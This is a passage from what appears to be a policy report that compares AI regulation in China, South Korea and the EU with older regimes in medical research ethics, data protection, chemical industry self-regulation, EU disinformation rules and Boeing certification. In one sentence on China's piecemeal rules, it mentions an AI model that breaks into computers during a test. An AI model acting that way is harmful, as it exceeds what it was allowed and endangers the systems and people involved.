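| China: synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| China: generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| China: labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
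| South Korea: enforcement decree | September 2025 | January 2026 | 4 months |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | July 2020 | January 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| EU: first bans in the AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |

China's measures on generative AI took about half as long as the OECD's non-binding principles, which took eight months from the first expert meeting to adoption. The comparison slightly understates China's time because it counts only from when officials already had a text to publish. Even so, the dates refute the claim that binding rules always arrive too late. China's rule on synthetic media took effect two months before the release of GPT-4, and regulators had started drafting it well before most people had used a chatbot.

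China's authoritarian government may explain how quickly it made binding rules, but the Korean decree suggests that existing legal authority may also explain it. South Korea, a democracy, completed its binding decree in little more than four months, including 40 days for public comment, because a statute had already authorized a ministry to write it. Chinese agencies also wrote that country's four rules under older laws on cybersecurity and data. In Seoul and Brussels, the slow part was getting a broad statute through a legislature. A country could pass such a statute once, with general duties, and leave the details that age quickly to a regulator. A drawback of this arrangement is that the rules may still be unclear, as in South Korea, where the decree left companies unsure what counted as high-impact.

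China has also been slow to pass broad legislation. Its cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the country still has only separate rules. On 3 November 2026 the government's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The promise is a sign that officials see limits in regulating one application at a time, since a rule about chatbots or labels does little to address a model that breaks into computers during a test.

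### Speed and censorship

The Chinese rules also serve political control. A single article of the measures on generative AI requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", prohibits output that incites people to subvert the state, and prohibits discrimination. The algorithm rule protects delivery workers and lets users switch off personalised recommendations, but it also requires platforms to promote "positive energy", a party phrase for content that supports the official line. Many of the questions chatbots must refuse are political.

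Censorship also affected which uses China regulated first. The filing duty depends on a service's capacity to influence opinion, so a chatbot has to file, while an employer's internal software for ranking applicants generally does not. China's 2021 data protection law does give applicants some protection, since it requires automated decisions to be fair and lets people object to significant decisions made by software alone. But the regulator put most of its effort into speech, and its speed there is only weak evidence that it could deal with biased hiring as quickly.

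Chinese officials did consult on their rules. The April 2023 draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires "effective measures" to improve it. The EU similarly softened its demand for error-free data. Chinese companies and academics could argue about what was technically possible, but they could not campaign against the censorship, vote out the officials responsible or ask an independent court to strike down the rules, as a California judge did with a law on election deepfakes. Europe and South Korea spent some of the years they took over their statutes on arguments of this kind, and a faster process that skipped them would have been worse.

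Another government could adopt the labelling steps without the rules on speech. The EU is introducing its own machine-readable marks. But a government borrowing from China would need to be careful with the details, because China also requires providers of synthetic media tools to verify their users' real identities. Combined with hidden labels and stored records, this requirement could help officials find the author of a satirical video as easily as they could find a fraudster.

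### The wider picture in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied what governments do when they host no developer of frontier models. Their sample of "AI middle powers" comprises the European Union and 19 countries or territories, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not China or the United States. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official texts for instruments that define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it, and found 101. From these they extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They coded each provision separately for the legal force of its source document and the strength of its wording.

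Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. According to the study, half the jurisdictions (ten) have no binding instrument of their own on general-purpose AI in the four areas. It lists nine of these, including Japan, Switzerland and Israel, as well as France and Germany, which rely on EU law. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. All ten have data protection or consumer laws that can apply to AI.

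The wording is often firmer than the law behind it. The researchers coded 94 provisions as requirements, with words such as "must", but most of these are outside hard law. Some are in bills that have not passed, such as those in Kenya and Chile, and bind nobody. Others are in Japan's procurement guideline, which a company has to follow if it wants the contract. Guidance from a financial supervisor can be even stronger. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues its AI guidance as soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

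These findings support Japan's argument that a rule's legal form is an incomplete guide to how much pressure it puts on companies. They also show that the pressure usually comes from an authority that already controls something the company needs, such as a licence or a contract. A developer that wants neither can treat even mandatory wording as advice. The researchers found no binding duty outside the EU for any provider of general-purpose AI to report a serious incident.

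The study has several weaknesses. The researchers chose the sample for its range, so its percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They used AI tools to extract much of the material and to translate the Korean texts, though an outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They are also inconsistent about Korea, reporting in their summary that no binding duty to evaluate a model exists outside the EU but later counting Article 30 of the Korean act as one. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2026) titles that article "Support for verification and certification", which suggests help more than an obligation.

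Few of these governments have used the quickest route to binding rules, which is for an authority to make regulations under an existing statute. Only six of the 101 instruments are regulations of this kind. Five implement laws on other subjects, such as online safety or elections, and the sixth, Korea's decree, was made under a general AI law.

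## Medical research and data protection: principles that became law

Medical research and data protection both had respected ethical principles long before most people in those fields had to follow them. The United States made research ethics a condition of federal funding in 1974, after a scandal. The European Union put principles on personal data, some dating from 1973, into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Both fields have decades of experience with the same principles, so it is possible to compare how they worked before and after they gained legal force. Most AI laws are too new for such a comparison.

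### Codes that researchers could ignore

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came out of the trial of 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle is that a person must consent voluntarily to an experiment. No nation ever adopted it as law, according to *Evolution of informed consent in research*. Ghooi (2011), in *The Nuremberg Code*, traces six of its ten principles to German guidelines of 1931, which were in force during the experiments. Some defendants apparently asked the court to judge them by those guidelines.

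In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a fuller code for medical researchers than the Nuremberg Code. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article on the ethics of American research. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that he reviewed 100 consecutive articles published in "an excellent journal" in 1964 and found 12 that raised serious concerns. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* says his 1966 article described 22 studies by respected researchers, with faults such as missing consent and extra risk to participants. The 12% figure is rough because Beecher alone judged the articles. Most of the research predates Helsinki, so it is evidence only of the weakness of the Nuremberg Code.

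The Tuskegee study continued after both codes were adopted. From 1932, the US Public Health Service observed the course of untreated syphilis in about 400 poor Black men in Alabama. Researchers did not tell the men their diagnosis, let them think they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became available in the late 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press journalist Jean Heller reported on it.

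The Tuskegee syphilis study was never secret. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the researchers published updates in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, began objecting in 1966, but in 1969 an official panel let the study continue. AI laws that rely mainly on publication, such as California's, risk a similar failure, because publishing a document protects people only if some of its readers are willing and able to act on it.

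### Committee review as a condition of funding

Congress held hearings on Tuskegee and passed the National Research Act in July 1974. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued its first binding regulations for researchers the same year. The Act created a national commission to identify the principles that should underlie such rules, and the commission set them out in the Belmont Report of 1979. The government therefore bound researchers before it settled its principles, although officials could draw on older codes. Supporters of soft law recommend the opposite order.

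The commission attached a practical method to each of its three principles, as *Personalized Trial Ethics and Institutional Review Board Submissions* explains:

| Principle | What it asks of researchers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Increase the benefits and reduce the risk of harm | Weighing risks against benefits |
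| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of participants |

The department's successor and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the principles into regulations in 1981, according to *Certificates of confidentiality*. In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared version, known as the Common Rule. It works in four steps:

1. A university that wants federal money for research on people promises the government in writing that it will follow the rule.
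2. The researcher submits a plan and a consent form to an institutional review board. This committee has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the university.
3. The board approves the plan, demands changes or refuses. The research cannot begin without approval, and the board can stop it later.
4. If the university breaks the rule, the government can suspend its research.

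The last step is a credible threat. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, the government suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days.

Much of this could work for AI. A review committee can refuse a project, which Google's short-lived ethics council could not do, and the methods turn vague values into questions that can be answered. But medicine already had the professional norms and licensing that Mittelstadt finds missing in AI. The government also paid for much of the medical research, whereas frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 690,000 users saw to study their emotions, and the Common Rule did not apply because the company ran the experiment with its own money.

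The FDA's rules are a closer model for AI than the Common Rule. They cover privately funded trials, because a company needs the agency's permission to sell a new drug. A government could likewise make access to its market depend on following AI rules, as China does with chatbots. Consent would be harder to copy, because a trial has a start date and a list of participants who can refuse, while an employer's ranking software affects people who may never learn that it exists.

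### Delay, paperwork and uneven decisions

Researchers complain that review boards are slow and inconsistent. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve approved it through a quick procedure, and two took it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent.

The boards took an average of 14 days to approve submissions, but the local researchers had already spent an average of 45 days preparing them, so faster review would not have helped much. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations caused part of the delay in preparation. This resembles South Korea's trouble with "high-impact" AI, where companies did not know which duties applied to them.

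Other boards took longer. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that boards at many sites took a median of 38.5 days (range 0 to 139) to reach a final decision on two protocols. Most of the changes they requested were to the consent documents, which fits the complaint that review has become a paperwork exercise. A literature review in *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that was delayed six to eight months because it needed approval from many committees. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and found that high workload was among the causes of delay.

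These studies measure time and consistency, which are easy to count, but not how many people the boards protected or how many useful treatments were delayed, so they can't settle whether review does more good than harm. They do identify problems that a government could fix without abandoning the law. Since 2020, for example, the revised Common Rule has generally required American institutions collaborating on a federally funded study to rely on a single board. If several outside auditors apply a loose standard to the same AI model, they will probably reach different conclusions too.

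### The fair information principles

In 1973 the same department that was responsible for the Tuskegee study published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a report on the personal data that organisations were starting to keep on computers. Governments in North America and Europe built on it. The US Federal Trade Commission later reduced the results to four fair information practice principles:

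- **Notice.** Tell people what data you collect and what you do with it.
- **Choice.** Let them decide whether you may use it for anything else.
- **Access.** Let them see the data and challenge mistakes.
- **Security.** Keep the data accurate and safe.

Congress applied similar principles to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974 but left most companies out. The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 contained eight principles, including limits on collecting personal data and a requirement to state the purpose in advance. Like the OECD's AI principles of 2019, they were not binding. Europe moved towards law sooner. Sweden had a national data law by 1973. In 1995 the EU adopted a directive that each member state had to put into its own law, and the GDPR replaced it in 2018.

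The old principles are easy to recognise in the GDPR. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) lists rights to see, correct and delete one's data, and to object to decisions based on automated processing. Companies must say why and on what legal basis they process data, and must report a data breach within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

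This history weakens the claim that legislators cannot write rules for fast-changing technology. Officials wrote the first principles for mainframe computers, and the principles still made sense for smartphones because they concern what an organisation owes the people whose data it holds. A duty not to discriminate in hiring could last equally well. There is less reason to expect rules for frontier models to last, because the models' most serious dangers, such as breaking into other organisations' computers, became a practical problem only recently.

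### A test of self-regulation on American websites

While Europe legislated, the United States let websites regulate themselves. In March 1998, the Federal Trade Commission surveyed more than 1,400 sites. It found that 92% of the 674 general commercial sites collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 children's sites, 89% collected information from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The Commission reported these results in June 1998, and Congress passed a children's privacy law four months later.

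For everyone else, the Commission gave industry more time. Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, repeated the survey in 1999, and the Commission ran another in early 2000. It covered a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. This time staff also checked each site's statements against the four principles. To meet the notice principle, for example, a site had to post a privacy policy and say something about what data it collected, how it used the data and whether it shared the data with others. The figures below come from the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) and a dissent attached to it.

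| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Random sample: all four principles, at least in part | Not measured | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: all four principles, at least in part | Not measured | 22% | 42% |

The jump from 14% to 66% exaggerates the improvement, because the 1998 sample represented all American commercial sites and the later samples represented only busy ones. The other comparison understates it, because the 2000 survey set a stricter test than Culnan's. Orson Swindle, who voted against the report, makes this point in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* and says that the 2000 results on the most comparable measure were 25% and 57%.

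A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation could not bring the rest of the market up to the standard of its leaders, and asked Congress for a law. Swindle objected that no voluntary scheme reaches every company, and that his colleagues had not estimated the cost of legislation. He cited one lawyer's estimate that the children's law would cost each of her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year, and press reports that some small companies had stopped serving children. These complaints are fair, but even on his figures, three-quarters of the ordinary sites did not promise all four protections, although they had known for two years that the Commission was watching.

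The survey also counted sites' promises without checking their conduct. A site could pass on security by stating that it took steps to protect data, whether or not it did, but failed if it said nothing, however good its security was. Thomas Leary, another commissioner, worried in a separate statement (2000) that a bare mention of privacy could mislead people into thinking they were well protected. He favoured a law on disclosure, which was narrower than what the majority wanted.

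The Commission's survey is better evidence on self-regulation than the scores AI companies received for their White House commitments, because it sampled ordinary websites instead of volunteers. It also suggests that under voluntary AI principles, most firms will publish something, the best-known firms will do more, and many of the rest will leave out the expensive parts. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI. Few companies build frontier models, so a government can monitor them all, but a serious safety test costs far more than posting a statement about data.

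Congress did not pass the general law. In 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and pledged to enforce companies' privacy promises more strictly. That approach can produce large penalties, such as the $5 billion Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 for violating an earlier settlement over deceptive privacy claims. But it is much harder to use against a company that has made no privacy promises.

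### What the GDPR cost

The most common economic objection to the GDPR is that it helped the large companies it was supposed to restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The fall in use was partly what the law intended, since fewer companies received people's data. But Johnson describes the fall as short-lived and finds that the GDPR generally harmed small firms more than large ones.

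The most dramatic estimate concerns phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not value the privacy people gained, although NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive.

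The University of Oxford (2022) published a reply arguing that this study probably overestimates the exits because it has no control group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. Without one, the researchers may have blamed the law for apps that disappeared for other reasons. A good control group is hard to find because, as Johnson explains, the GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, it also covers foreign firms that target Europeans, and some global companies applied their changes worldwide.

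Research on investment has a stronger design. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that young European technology firms struck fewer deals and raised less money after May 2018, relative to firms elsewhere. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with other industries, in Europe and the United States, before and after the regulation took effect. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU investor fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. A recession across Europe could not easily explain that drop, because it would have hit other European industries too. But the law did not create Europe's shortage of capital. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*,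 annual venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States.

The direction of these findings is fairly consistent, but the size of the effects is uncertain. CNIL (2025), the French data protection regulator, also thinks precise figures are probably impossible to get. For AI, the findings mainly imply that the official estimates for the AI Act may omit the most important costs, such as products that small firms withdraw and customers who move to a larger supplier to be safe.

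### Billions in fines, millions collected

Under the GDPR, a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Google, Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Johnson notes that this gives firms a reason to base themselves where they expect a weaker regulator.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed 35 fines worth just over €4 billion by April 2026, according to its *Fines* page, but had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. An Irish fine is payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Of the 12 fines above €1 million, all against technology companies, 11 were under appeal, including a €1.2 billion fine against Meta. Meta had paid the other, a €17 million fine that makes up most of the money collected. Of the 23 smaller fines, mostly against public bodies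 and local organisations, 20 had been paid, including a credit union's €5,000 fine.

An unpaid fine can still influence a company. The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) suggests that Meta expects to pay a lot eventually. Courts may also uphold fines, as Ireland's High Court did in June 2026 when it confirmed that TikTok had broken the law by transferring Europeans' data to China and left its €530 million fine in place. But the court told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending the transfers, and TikTok could continue them in the meantime. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) considers that order the part that matters commercially.

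The investigations are slow too. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million for how it handled people's location data. The commission had opened the inquiry in February 2020, following complaints that go back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Google had changed several of its practices by the time of the fine. The money will probably take longer still to arrive, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). If a case about an AI model released in 2026 took as long, the decision would come in 2033, when the model would almost certainly be obsolete.

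In December 2025, the EU published a regulation to try to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It sets a deadline of 12 months for simple cases and 15 months for complex ones, according to Mondaq, though regulators can extend the 15-month deadline. The law firm Matheson says the regulation covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission supervises them, so OpenAI cannot choose its regulator by choosing where to open an office. National authorities still supervise hiring software. AI changes quickly, so the Commission's power to change or withdraw a model is likely to matter more than a fine that a company can contest for years.

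## Chemicals, social media and aircraft: how far firms can police themselves

Governments have let chemical companies, social media platforms and aircraft makers check much of their own conduct, with varying degrees of legal backing. American chemical companies ran a programme that no regulator enforced. Online platforms in Europe signed a voluntary code on disinformation, which the EU later attached to a binding law. Boeing needed a licence to sell a new aircraft, but the regulator let its employees do many of the checks. The chemical programme comes first because economists have measured its effect on pollution.

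### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. At the end of the decade, the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

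The codes prescribed procedures, not results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

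King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. In simplified form:

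*relative emissions* = *actual emissions* − *emissions expected for that size and branch*

Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. With that control, the estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. The cautious conclusion is that membership brought no visible improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

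Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution were the most eager to join, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on Dow Chemical's plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into Responsible Care without changing anything else at its plant in Louisiana.

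They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of progress. The exact figure depends on the method. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It reported increases of 7% to 9% in several analyses and no clear effect in others. Neither the draft nor the later study found that members became cleaner on average.

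### Why dirty companies joined

Poor performers had the most to gain from joining the programme. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company that had an accident could point to it as evidence that it had not been careless. Membership also made dirty companies harder to tell apart from clean ones. Members had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, since the association neither checked their plants nor expelled anyone. Stricter discipline was also difficult because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

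Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have saved $180 million a year. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, voluntary AI rules should work better against the theft of a developer's models than against hiring software that rejects the wrong people.

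In 2002, the trade association answered its critics by saying that it had modernised the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to hire independent auditors to certify its management system, and had to renew the certificate every three years.

The audits seem to have had little effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

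*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, suggests why. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, however much it polluted, so a heavy polluter with good records could pass. The auditors in September's White House accord have a similar task.

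Outside certification can still be useful. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others. Responsible Care's auditors may also have arrived too late to add much, because government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

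### Doing just enough to avoid a law

A weak programme can still serve its members well if it persuades people that no law is necessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this strategy, known as pre-emption. Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. Companies can move first and improve their conduct just enough that the campaign is no longer worth the trouble. Put simply, citizens campaign only if

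*L* − *V* > *C*

where *L* is what the law would be worth to them, *V* is what the companies' voluntary measures are worth, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and the campaign would cost $30 million. The companies can then avoid the law by offering measures that the public values at $70 million. The other figures in this example are also invented:

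| $ million | Law, after a campaign | Voluntary measures worth $70 million | Measures that only look worth $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit to the public | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Cost of the campaign | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost to the companies | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Net gain to society | 30 | 45 | 15 |

With honest measures, the public is as well off as it would have been under the law after paying for the campaign, and the companies save $15 million. With the overrated measures, the public gives up a law that would have left it $50 million better off. Whether pre-emption helps or harms society therefore depends largely on whether people can tell what the companies have done.

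In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, Lyon used Responsible Care as an example and argued that self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because disappointed campaigners can still press for a law with the resources they saved. But campaigners must first learn that self-regulation has fallen short. King and Lenox's study appeared about a decade after Responsible Care began, and they needed federal pollution data for it.

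People may also settle for less than the model assumes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. Some of those people may have judged correctly that less law was needed. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an AI pledge's strength by its number of signatures.

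None of this happens unless the threat of a law is credible. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure that threat, and found that companies cut toxic releases more when membership increased. If AI companies respond in the same way, their voluntary safeguards should weaken as legislation becomes less likely. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits this pattern, because the company partly blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

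Lyon worried more about voluntary programmes that governments organise, which include the White House pledges. In the United States, officials tend to create them after a stricter proposal has failed. President Clinton proposed an energy tax in 1993, abandoned it by June, and offered companies subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. An industry that expects a voluntary programme when a stricter proposal fails has more reason to fight the next one.

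Voluntary action can also speed up legislation. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. This suggested to governments that a ban would be affordable, and in 1990 they amended the Montreal Protocol to phase out production by 2000. DuPont led the market for substitutes, so it benefited from the stricter rule. An AI company with better safeguards than its rivals could have a similar motive to support legislation, whereas an industry acting together is more likely to want to prevent it.

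### Europe's code on disinformation

The European Union at first relied on technology companies' promises to deal with false information online. A lot of disinformation is legal, and legislators did not want to decide which statements were true. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. They agreed to reduce advertising income for sites that spread disinformation, make political advertisements transparent and act against fake accounts. The companies reported on their own progress. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the companies applied it inconsistently and gave outsiders too little data to check the results.

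A stronger code with 44 commitments followed in June 2022. Twitter, now X, left it in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. It could do so without breaking any law or incurring a penalty.

Three months later, the Digital Services Act began to apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, take steps to reduce them, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the code, which Musk's company could leave, these duties apply for as long as it operates in the European market.

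The Commission made the code part of this system from 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, as it is for the general-purpose AI Code of Practice. A platform that signs can use the commitments to show that it is reducing risks, and its auditors must check every year whether it keeps them. If a platform refuses to take part without explaining why, the Commission can count that against it when deciding whether it has broken the law.

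Some companies promised less once their promises would carry legal weight. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. A government that plans to give a voluntary code legal weight should expect this and decide beforehand which commitments it is willing to lose.

On 5 December 2025, after a two-year case, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. X had sold blue check marks, once a sign that the company had verified an account, to people whose identity it had not meaningfully checked. It had also kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The last two breaches made it harder for outsiders to find out what was happening on the platform.

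Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches. X is still contesting the fine in court. In September the United States government backed X's challenge, and the EU said it was ready to defend the decision, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The episode suggests that a regulator can sometimes get a company to change its conduct before the dispute over a fine is settled.

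Meta's cases are at different stages. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had found fault with addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, such as endless scrolling. On 3 December, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported another demand, that Meta improve how users flag illegal posts.

On the same day, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over fraudulent advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Europeans had seen these advertisements billions of times. Some used AI to imitate public figures who had supposedly grown rich from an investment. According to the Commission, Meta identified the risk in its own annual assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four. The Commission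 opened the case in April 2024. It has not fined Meta in this case, and Meta can still reply.

If the Commission is right, Meta did much of what a transparency law requires without fixing the problem. The same could happen with frontier AI developers' risk reports. But under the Digital Services Act, an official eventually compared the reports with the platform and can now order changes, which nobody could do under the 2018 code. None of these cases shows that Europeans encounter less disinformation than they did in 2018.

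### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

Aircraft makers work under a far stricter system. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new design before airlines can fly it, and every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Because the FAA has never had enough engineers to examine everything, and the manufacturer knows its product better, the law lets the agency appoint the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. These employees, still paid by the manufacturer, check designs and test results against the FAA's rules and approve many of them.

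This arrangement has a good record in many respects. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed large numbers of people, and the FAA delegated checks throughout that time. A ban on delegation would have slowed the approval of safer aircraft as well as dangerous ones.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of letting firms police themselves. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. A false reading from a single sensor could set it off. During development Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know this, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the software. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which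 killed 346 people.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. Delegation was not the only cause, since deception can defeat any regulator. But delegation meant that fewer officials examined the design themselves, and it left more of the checking to people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved quickly. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the design all along, but did not know enough about it to do so.

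Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and it later did the same for the 787. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again certify all its new aircraft of both types, according to Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026). The decision covers the inspection of individual aircraft as they leave the factory, whereas the failure with MCAS happened at an earlier stage, when the FAA approved the design.

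Closer scrutiny of designs has been slow. The FAA certified the largest 737 MAX, the MAX 10, only in October 2026, after years of delays (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The approval triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Regulators licensing AI models would face the same choice between delegating checks to developers and making developers wait.

### Informed outsiders

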